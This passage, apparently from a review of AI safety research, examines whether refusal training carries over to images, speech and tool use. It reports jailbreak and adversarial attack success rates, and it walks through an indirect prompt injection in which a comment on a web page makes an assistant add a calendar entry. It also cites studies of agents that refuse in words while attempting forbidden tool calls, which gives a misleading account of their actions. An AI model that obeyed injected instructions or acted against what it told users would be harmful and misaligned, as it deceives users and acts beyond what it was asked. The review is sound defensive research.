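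Attacks transfer much better to current models when the aim is to make a model misdescribe a picture. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its tests used 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures, so a success appears to mean that the model misidentified the picture. Such an error isn't in itself a failure of safety training, and the 66.7% doesn't measure harmful compliance. The error could still matter for safety if a refusal depended on recognising what the picture showed.

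### Rewriting the request as text

If a model refuses a request in text and answers it in a picture, a developer can try turning the picture back into text. Broomfield and colleagues built a defence that does this in three steps:

1. A model rewrites the user's message and pictures as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The main model responds to the rewritten instruction.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the main model answers the original message and pictures.

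The team tested the defence on GPT-4o, which did both the rewriting and the answering. The defence cut the success rate of the two image attacks that had worked best on this model from 44% to 6%. Refusals of harmless requests in the same formats rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used safety system from Nvidia, cut the attack success rate to a similar 7% but refused 42% of the harmless requests.

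The defence involved no new training and no second model. GPT-4o could extract the request from the pictures, and it usually refused once the request was in plain English. This suggests that its text safety training was sound but that the original pictures had failed to trigger it.

The defence gives the model two chances to refuse, but that alone probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. If the model had seen the original pictures twice and each chance had been independent, an attack that worked 44% of the time would have got past both 19% of the time (0.44²), which is still three times the measured rate. Real attempts on the same request would probably be less independent, so even more attacks would get past both. The instruction to state the core intent of a message may also have helped by drawing attention to the harm, which a neutral transcription would not do.

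The test covered one older model and two attacks, neither of which adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to make the rewritten version look harmless. If that worked, the third step would pass the original to the model unchanged. Each request also takes up to three model calls instead of one.

Song, Han and colleagues report that a similar method restored refusals for hard-to-read images. They told the model to transcribe the text, judge whether it was safe, and only then respond.

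### Refusals that pictures fail to trigger

Experiments on the internal activations of open models support the same interpretation. Zhang, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction from text prompts, then shifted the activations for harmless image prompts along it. The four models they tested began refusing 68% to 92% of these prompts, compared with at most 18% after shifts of the same size in other directions. The refusal mechanism therefore still worked when an image was present.

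The team also estimated how far along this direction an input had to be before the model would refuse, with separate thresholds for text and images. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text prompts passed the threshold but only 43% of the versions with images did. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the shares were 89% and 52%. Further training that moved harmful image prompts past the threshold raised refusals to 99% on average.

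When D'Incà and colleagues strengthened the text-based refusal direction, models refused more video jailbreaks, which suggests that the text-trained mechanism is useful for video as well as still images.

But the text mechanism seems to work less well when a scene shows harm without stating it in words. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed ten open models images of harmful scenes and images of harmful text, and asked the same neutral question each time, requesting the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged across models from 10% to 93% for the scenes and from 62% to 100% for the text, and every model refused the text more often. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because a scene can leave doubt about what the user wants that a written request usually doesn't.

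The researchers then looked for individual neurons, the smallest units of the network, that caused refusals. They found 48 to 130 per model using text. Disabling these neurons lowered refusals of openly harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of pictures of harmful scenes shown with the neutral question by 20 points, so these neurons were partly responsible for refusals of pictures too. An equivalent search using pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect on refusals of new pictures.

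This pattern also appeared in models trained on images and text together from the start, so adding vision late can't be the whole explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers will probably need to train directly on visual representations instead of relying on the text mechanism. Zhang, Li and colleagues' more optimistic result covers only harmful intentions that a user could also express in text, and they explicitly exclude harm that exists only in the picture.

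## Experiments on speech and other audio

Unlike many pictures of scenes, a spoken request usually has an exact written equivalent, so researchers can give a model the same sentence as text and as speech and compare the replies directly. In some cases, though, the speaker's age or mood should change the answer.

### Two designs for voice systems

In the older design, one program transcribes the user's speech and passes the text to an ordinary language model. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), this design remains widely used because it works with existing text models. The text model's safety training should apply as usual.

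Transcription errors can change the phrasing of an unsafe request or drop the words that a text filter relies on, according to *AudioGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for audio. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) found that spoken attacks succeeded more often than typed ones even on FunAudioLLM, which transcribes speech first.

The newer design takes in sound directly. An encoder and a connector convert the recording into input for the language model, much as in a vision-language model. Some models instead convert sound into audio tokens, which the language model processes alongside text tokens. In both cases, how well safety training on text carries over to speech depends on how well the model matches speech to text.

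Some of these models behave much like a transcriber joined to a text model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared several of them with systems that joined a transcriber to the same language model. When Ultravox and its transcriber-based counterpart both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its counterpart. Background noise also hurt the direct-audio models more. In quiet conditions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2 points more accurate than a transcriber-based system at judging whether a review was positive, but 5.6 points less accurate in the loudest noise. Billa tested ordinary tasks rather than refusals, so these results suggest only that text safety training could carry over to some direct-audio models almost as easily as it applies to a text model.

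### Refusals of typed and spoken requests

Early tests gave conflicting results. The survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) reports that models often accepted spoken requests even when they could refuse similar typed ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports similar results for text and audio. OpenAI converted its text safety tests to speech and found that GPT-4o, which takes in sound directly, avoided unsafe output in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the audio tests. It avoided over-refusal in 81% of the text tests and 82% of the audio tests.

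OpenAI concluded that the safety training for text output had carried over to audio. But it had also trained the model on a variety of voices, so the test can't isolate the effect of text training. As further protection, the released product used a classifier to check transcripts of both sides of the conversation.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, which succeeded 17.0% of the time as text and 21.5% of the time as speech. Four models had much larger gaps than the rest:

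| Model | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% |
| Average of the other eight | 12.1% | 13.7% |

Spirit LM and SpeechGPT probably seemed safer with speech because they understood little of it. They correctly answered fewer than 10% of a set of spoken four-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. On each of the other eight models, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, speech raised the attack success rate by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, or at most about eight of the 246 requests.

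Carry-over can fail badly, as it did in the two models that became much less safe. Peng and colleagues plotted the activations of LLaMA-Omni and found that typed harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, while spoken ones formed a single cluster. In Qwen2-Audio, which was about equally safe in both formats, harmful and harmless spoken requests formed separate groups. This fits the argument that refusals carry over when internal representations match across formats.

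Peng and colleagues recommend audio tokens as the safer design, but their results only weakly support this. GLM-4-Voice, which uses audio tokens, was about as safe with speech as with text, but so was Qwen2-Audio, which does not use them. Spirit LM and SpeechGPT also use audio tokens.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found almost no loss of refusals. It used a much larger set of harmful requests in English and Chinese, with 8,708 test items, and also included single-message jailbreaks. The table shows how often each model refused in English.

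| Model | Plain request, typed | Plain request, spoken | Jailbreak, typed | Jailbreak, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 22.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 17.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 24.3% | 29.4% |

The three open models refused plain spoken requests at rates within about one point of those for typed requests, while both Gemini models refused the spoken requests more often. Jailbreaks greatly reduced refusals in both formats, and only Kimi-Audio was less safe against spoken jailbreaks than typed ones. The judge counted harmless deflections as refusals, so some of the models' apparent resistance to spoken jailbreaks may come from failing to follow them.

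These results apply to clear speech, because Wang and colleagues discarded any clip in which an automatic transcriber got more than 5% of the words wrong. They also can't show whether the refusals carried over from text training, since a developer may have used recordings to train its model to refuse.

A model that follows one safety rule as well in speech as in text may not do so for another. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave models a credential, such as an account number or password, and asked them to repeat, format, check or save it. The researchers wanted the models never to restate it, a strict standard if the user is dictating her own details. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the credential in 23.9% of the typed cases and 77.7% of the spoken ones, even though it refused harmful requests more often in speech. The open models disclosed credentials slightly less often in speech than in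 text. Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the credentials in clear English speech as sensitive but disclosed 88.8% of them, so a failure to recognize sensitive information doesn't fully explain the disclosures.

### Accent, language, tone and background sound

The speaker's voice had little effect on average. In Peng and colleagues' tests, harmful requests succeeded 22.1% of the time in a standard synthetic American voice and between 22.1% and 24.5% of the time in British, Indian and Australian accents. Success rates for male and female voices differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Recordings by six human volunteers succeeded 21.5% of the time, which suggests that the synthetic speech used in most of these studies did not greatly distort the results.

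Some individual models were less consistent. Requests to Spirit LM succeeded 27% of the time in the standard voice and about 40% of the time in each of the other accents. SALMONN's rate fell from 39% to 19% with a British accent. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o refused consistently across 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries.

Wang and colleagues varied accent, age, emotion and background sound together. In English, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 0.7 points, but in Chinese the largest fall was 3.4 points. The transcription filter may have hidden some of the effect of accents, because it removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with at most 5.3% for any Chinese accent.

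Language had a larger effect than accent. Peng and colleagues translated the requests into nine languages, and the average attack success rate fell in all of them, to between 6.5% and 18.9%. This is probably more because the models understood the requests poorly than because they were safer, since many had little training in languages other than English. Qwen2-Audio, however, became less safe in most of the nine languages. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages within a spoken request can substantially weaken refusals.

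*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) compared typed requests with the same requests spoken in neutral and emotional voices. Typhoon-audio gave unsafe replies to 45% of the typed requests, 64% of those in a neutral voice and 72% of those in an angry one. Most of the increase came from the switch to speech rather than from the angry tone. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1% of the typed requests and 7% of those in a neutral voice, but its rate of unsafe replies fell slightly, from 2.3% to 1.5%.

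There is less evidence on how sound quality and interruptions affect safety. OpenAI's testers saw signs that the model was less safe when recordings were poor or contained noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted it, but the company called this evidence anecdotal.

Small effects can matter a lot to an attacker who can try many altered recordings. Peng and colleagues found that one plain recording of each request succeeded against GPT-4o-Audio 3.3% of the time, while at least one of 600 altered versions succeeded for 65.4% of the requests. If each version had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of the 600 would succeed about 70% of the time, so the 65.4% figure doesn't show that changing the sound of a request usually defeats a model.

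Background sound and tone can also affect whether models refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models on spoken requests that seem harmful but aren't. The models refused fewer of these requests when also given a written description of the background context. They apparently made too little use of that context when it came only as sound.

### Text attacks read aloud

If a model treats speech much like text, jailbreaks written as text should also work when spoken. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models that take in sound directly. They applied three published text attacks to 100 harmful requests, first as typed prompts and then as synthetic speech, and compared these with four attacks designed for audio. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies, from 0 to 1, for the most effective attack of each kind.

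| Model | Text attack, typed | Text attack, spoken | Attack designed for audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

On four of the five models, the best spoken text attack did better than the best attack designed for audio. Typed attacks did best on every model, so speaking the attacks made them somewhat less effective.

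The text attacks could use 20 or more prompts for each request before the researchers converted the result to speech, while the audio attacks used between one and ten versions, so the comparison is uneven. The results show that text attacks can remain effective when spoken, but are weaker evidence that text attacks work better than audio attacks given equal effort.

Peng and colleagues report that attacks designed for audio generally did better than text attacks read aloud, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding. But the most successful attack they class as audio, with a 96.2% success rate, was essentially a text attack. They had a language model rewrite a text prompt up to 30 times and then converted it to speech. The attack's success is therefore consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding.

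*AudioJailbreak* disagrees more directly, finding that simply converting advanced text jailbreaks to speech was ineffective on models that take in sound directly. The type of attack may explain some of the disagreement, because speech preserves ordinary sentences much better than symbols and layout. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), results also depended on the model. A spoken, enhanced version of one story-based attack raised its success rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 44% to 58% but lowered it on Qwen2.5-Omni from 99% to 85%.

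### Does close matching explain the results?

Chen and colleagues attribute the success of text attacks converted to speech to training that gives speech and text similar internal representations. This training improves a model's understanding of speech, but it may also expose the model to attacks developed for text.

They support the argument with a mathematical bound. Let *P*(text) be the probability of an unsafe reply to a set of typed attacks and *P*(audio) the probability for the spoken versions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, δ, measures how much the model's internal representations of the two sets differ, and is 0 if their distributions are identical. If the reply depends only on these representations, then

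|*P*(audio) − *P*(text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

With a divergence of 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so an attack that works 80% of the time as text would work at least 70% of the time as speech. At a divergence of 2 or more, the bound is uninformative, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence in two models. The table compares those estimates with the harmfulness scores for each of the three text attacks.

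| Model | Attack | Divergence | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The comparison between models supports the explanation. InteractiveOmni matched speech and text poorly, and all three attacks lost much of their effect when spoken.

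The results within Qwen2.5-Omni-7B are less convincing. AutoDAN-Turbo lost 0.25 and ReNeLLM 0.26, although ReNeLLM's divergence was 15 times as large. The proportional losses differ more, at 28% and 42%, but ReNeLLM relies on formatting that speech can't reproduce well. Its spoken version may have failed because it no longer contained the same instructions.

The estimates are also rough. To make the calculation stable, the researchers compressed each representation to 15 numbers, which may have removed differences that affect the reply. They also did not test whether changing how closely a model matches speech to text affects the attacks. Xu and colleagues did a similar experiment with images and found that bringing image and text activations closer together made text refusals carry over. Without such an experiment on speech, close matching is a plausible but unproven explanation for the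 spoken attacks' success.

### Refusals and weaknesses carry over together

The same bound applies to refusals. If typed requests produce unsafe replies 2% of the time and the divergence is 0.02, the spoken versions can produce them at most 12% of the time. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it separately. Their results for plain requests are encouraging, with an average harmfulness score across the five models of 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones. The share of replies without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10% for typed requests to 26% for spoken ones, but most of these replies evidently contained little harmful information.

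Close matching could therefore make text corpora more useful for protecting voice systems. A model trained to refuse a text jailbreak might also refuse it when spoken, but a weakness that remains in the text model would probably also appear in speech. Text corpora are already the main source of spoken tests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes several benchmarks that convert requests from collections such as AdvBench into speech. The bound does not protect against attacks that alter the sound itself, because these may disrupt the match between speech and text.

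Close matching also can't help when the words are harmless and only the voice reveals the risk. Wang and colleagues tested this with requests such as a child asking how to use a power drill. They told the models that the speaker's identity and tone might matter, and counted a response as safe only if it mentioned the child and either gave a warning or declined to help. GPT-4o-Audio gave a direct answer every time, and Gemini 3 Pro responded safely 39.5% of the time. When asked, Qwen3-Omni could tell whether a speaker was a child or an adult 90.0% of the time, but it took the child's age into account in only 0.5% of its answers.

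Adding a written statement that the speaker was a child raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of safe responses to 85.0%. The model could already apply the rule when the speaker's age was given in text, so more text examples would probably do little to fix the failure in speech. For angry speakers, a written cue raised the rate only from 16.3% to 32.0%. Text training might help more with anger, because the model often failed to respond safely even when the anger was stated in words.

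## Experiments comparing refusals in chat with tool calls

In most of the experiments on conversations, long prompts, images and speech, the request arrived in an unfamiliar form and the model answered in writing. With tools, the request can be an ordinary typed sentence, but the model can act on it as well as reply. The harmful request still comes from the user, which is a different problem from a third party hiding instructions in a tool's output.

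### Choosing between a reply and a tool call

A developer gives a model tools by adding text to its prompt that lists the tools, the information each one needs and the format of a call. The model generates a call one token at a time, just as it generates prose. Outside software looks for text in the right format, runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. One model turn can contain both prose and a call.

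Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied how models choose between calling a tool and replying in prose, mainly in Qwen3-8B. This model starts every tool call with a special token, so its first token shows which it has chosen. The team wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called a tool when asked to write a function and replied in prose when asked to discuss it. The team then took the average difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of request. On new coding requests, adding this difference to the activations turned every prose reply into a call, and subtracting it stopped every call. In long simulated support conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns that had been prose, and subtracting it stopped 37% of the calls.

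The text describing the tools made the model more likely to call them. The model had an 85% chance of starting a call when the request used a neutral verb, but only a 0.4% chance when it used a verb such as "discuss". When the prompt kept only the instructions on format, the chance was close to 100% for both kinds of verb. The model therefore called a tool by default on these tasks unless the request suppressed it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) similarly reports that agents often call tools they don't need, even though a simple classifier can usually predict from their activations whether a call is necessary.

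These tasks were harmless, but they suggest why training on written refusals might not be enough. Such training makes a model more likely to begin its reply by declining, but if the first token opens a tool call, the model has already passed the point where the refusal would start. If the training prompts included no tools, the training also never directly made a harmful call less likely. Carry-over then depends on whether the model learned to avoid helping with harmful requests or only to write refusals.

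### Agents in 2024

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, that each require two to eight simulated tools. Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the test requests, GPT-4o mini 22% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%. The paper suggests that safety training may not fully carry over to agents, but these rates alone can't show that, because a model that rarely refuses as an agent may also rarely refuse in chat.

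In 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues compared refusals in chat with those of an agent that operates a web browser. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat, while the browser agent complied with 74% of the harmful requests when simply asked.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model's chat reply can also conflict with its tool calls within one interaction. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested for this in six leading models from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model played an assistant in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law or computer infrastructure, with four or five simulated tools. Users typed requests for data that the assistant should not access, either directly or with a familiar kind of text jailbreak. Of the 17,420 usable runs, 3,887 used legitimate requests as controls.

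A run counted towards the main measure, called GAP, if it met two conditions:

- The model's final written reply refused the request and revealed none of the personal data planted in the tools.
- The model had attempted at least one forbidden tool call.

The researchers also varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. A safety version added instructions to check whether each action was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of making the call. A third version urged the model to call tools proactively. The table gives the share of attack runs with each result.

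| Model | Forbidden call: neutral | Forbidden call: safety | Forbidden call: tools urged | GAP: neutral | GAP: safety | GAP: tools urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
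| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Safety instructions reduced forbidden calls by every model, but 219 GAP cases remained in about 4,500 attack runs, and every model had some. Nearly half of these cases involved legal work. In 167 of the 219, the model made exactly one forbidden call.

A low GAP rate doesn't mean a model is safe, because a model that never refuses in words would score zero. When urged to use tools, GLM-4.7 attempted a forbidden call in 85% of runs, usually without refusing. Looking only at runs with a written refusal makes it easier to judge how reliable those refusals are. When urged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%.

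In one run, Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak in its written reasoning and rejected the role it was asked to play. It then tried to read four sets of live credentials, reasoning that access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The software blocked those calls. Across the experiment, blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, but it cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt.

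Much of the difference between models came from how readily they used tools. Claude made no calls in 74% of its neutral attack runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's surprising improvement when urged to use tools came mostly from making fewer calls. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore caution against reading the overall rates as a measure of safety training. But making no calls can be the right response to a request for forbidden data, so excluding those runs may hide good judgement.

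The researchers scored only the final reply, so a refusal could come after the model had looked up the data and determined that it shouldn't share it. The lookup is still a violation if it was forbidden, but the model may have switched from complying to refusing before it replied.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, counted refusals written in the same turn as a tool call, before the tool could return anything. They gave seven open models a tool that fetches web pages and made plain harmful requests based on HarmBench. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their calls, with rates ranging from 0% for Mistral 7B to 47% for Mistral Nemo. Seeing the returned data therefore can't explain every case where a model calls a tool but refuses in text. However, the models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and fetching a page is much less serious than reading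 credentials.

Counting only tool calls can also make a model look safer than it is. Mistral 7B fetched the page for 8% of the harmful requests, but it often answered the others from memory. When those answers are counted, it gave a harmful response to 67% of the requests.

*Mind the GAP* gave the models tools in every condition, so it doesn't show how many refusals in ordinary chat would disappear once the models had tools. It does show that a written refusal can be an unreliable sign of what an agent has done.

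### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared refusals in chat with tool calls for five open models. They wrote 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts were in matched sets of three, so each of the 384 harmful requests appeared once in chat without tools, once with tools, and once with tools and added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as those that requested protected records or left out a required approval.

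The main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat. If *R* is the number of those requests and *U* is the number of them that led to an unsafe call in the version with tools, the measure is

*D* = *U* / *R*.

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so *D* was 150/289, or 52%.

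The published rates also imply that about 59 (62%) of the other 95 requests, which Qwen had not refused in chat, led to an unsafe call. Qwen was therefore only slightly less likely to make an unsafe call when it had refused the request in chat. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for all five models.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat | Unsafe call after no refusal in chat |
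|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24.1% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14.1% |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe call if they had refused the request in chat, which is some evidence that safety training partly carries over to tool calls. But comparing models by their refusals in chat would be misleading, because Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often, yet Qwen made unsafe calls after more than twice as many of its refusals. Command R had a low rate of unsafe calls partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

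The system prompt also affected *D*. Compared with a neutral prompt, safety instructions lowered it from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 3% for Gemma. Adding pressure to the user's message raised *D* for Qwen and Mistral but not for the other three models, so most of the gap was present without that pressure.

Only the prompts in the tool conditions named particular tools, so the experiment changed both the wording of the request and the model's ability to act. Gong and colleagues' results on single verbs suggest that naming a tool may itself encourage a call.

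The calls were also simulated. In one example, a user asked Gemma to retrieve a patient's record without following the access procedure. Gemma wrote that it could not do so and asked for the patient's number, but in the same turn it issued a call for the protected record using a made-up number. On a real hospital system, that call would probably have failed. The models were small or old compared with the leading systems of 2026. Llama's rate of unsafe calls ranges from 29% to 61% in different parts of the paper, which different samples of prompts can't easily explain.

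In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) avoided the wording problem by using the same prompts and rules with and without tools. Two models broke no rules in text across 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, but with tools their violation rate reached as much as 85%. This comparison isn't perfectly even either, because a chatbot that can't move money may have fewer ways to break a rule about transactions.

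### Agent wording, visible tools and the instruction to act

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, first gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm in ordinary chat. They then introduced, one at a time, three changes that usually come together: they added a system prompt describing the model as an agent, made the tools visible while asking for an answer in prose, and told the model to act. The table gives the refusal rate at each stage.

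| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent wording only | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
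| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference to refusals. Refusals fell for every model once the tools were visible, even though the user had asked for prose, and fell again when the user told the model to act. In the third condition, the system prompt still encouraged tool calls, which conflicted with the user's request for prose. When the researchers removed that encouragement, refusals still fell for all eight models, but by less.

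The scoring method probably made some of these gaps look too small and others too large. With tools present, a model counted as complying only if it called the required function, so a harmful answer in prose counted as a refusal. In chat, the requests asked for actions the model could not carry out. Llama 3.1 8B declined 65% of the harmful chat requests and 21% of the harmless ones without giving a reason, so some of its apparent refusals may have had nothing to do with harm.

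The Gemma 4 models and gpt-oss-20b still refused at least two-thirds of the requests when told to act. The experiment can't show whether they refused because of training on written refusals or because of safety training that included tools.

### The refusal signal when tools are present

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside their five models. They computed a refusal direction for each model from its activations on chat prompts, taken just before the reply began. They then measured the strength of the refusal signal on a new prompt by how far its activations lay along this direction.

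In every model except Llama, the signal was weaker when tools were present. It also helped predict unsafe calls in all five models. Given two randomly chosen prompts, one that led to an unsafe call and one that did not, the signal was lower for the first 76% to 86% of the time.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset the signal in the tool condition to its value for the matching chat prompt. This stopped 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 34% of Command R's and 13% of Llama's. It stopped 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made only about 40. When the reset stopped an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

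Strengthening the signal further had a similar drawback. At the highest setting that kept its output coherent, Qwen made unsafe calls on 24% of harmful requests, down from 54%, but it also used tools for fewer harmless requests (48%, down from 66%). A smaller adjustment to Mistral reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use.

The limited effect of restoring the signal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the refusal direction may not have captured refusal well. Removing such a direction should make a model refuse less in chat, as it did in Command R, Mistral and Llama. But Qwen's refusal rate rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's also rose. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other directions, layers or positions in the text may also contribute to refusal.

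Rodríguez and colleagues calculated a similar direction but interpreted it as how harmful the model took a request to be. A direction computed from chat could still separate harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, so the models had not lost this information. Adding tools shifted the activations along this direction, but no more than along random ones. The weakening that Gupta and colleagues measured may therefore be part of a general change in activations.

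In chat, the models refused even requests that their activations represented as only mildly harmful, but with tools the threshold for refusal was generally higher. Among the third of harmful requests that appeared least harmful, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. This fits the evidence from conversations and images that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. The experiments could not determine whether the higher threshold came from pretraining, safety training or training to use tools.

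Nawal and colleagues found that the link between written refusals and tool calls also varies by model. Strengthening a refusal direction computed without tools lowered the rate of harmful calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo but raised it by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B, after allowing for the effect of a random change of the same size. Fine-tuning on written refusals alone also reduced harmful calls in some of the models they tested.

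## Experiments on instructions hidden in tool outputs

A model can recognise a harmful user request by its content, even if it then makes the wrong tool call. In an indirect prompt injection, the user's request and the planted instruction may both be harmless in themselves, so the model can't rely on their content to recognise the attack.

### From a web page to an action

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a recipe for leek soup online and list the ingredients. Someone has left a comment under the recipe telling any AI assistant that reads the page to add "buy a tuba" to its user's calendar. The attack then works as follows:

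1. The model writes a tool call to fetch the page.
2. Outside software runs the call and adds the page's text, including the comment, to the model's context, which is all the text the model draws on when it writes.
3. The model generates its next output from the whole context. It should list the ingredients, but it may treat the comment as a request and write a second tool call, this time to the calendar.
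4. The software runs any call in the right format, so the tuba goes into the calendar.
5. The model lists the ingredients. Unless it mentions the calendar, the user sees a correct answer and has no reason to check for anything else.

*Not what you've signed up for*, the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues that named the problem, reports that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page. An email or a shared file can also carry the instruction, and an attacker can send an email directly to the victim.

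Refusal training gives a model no reason to refuse an injected instruction that is harmless in itself, such as a reminder to buy a tuba. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they look legitimate to it.

### Scoring the task as well as the attack

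In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger. Pairing tasks with goals from the same setting gives 629 security cases. The benchmark reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
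- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
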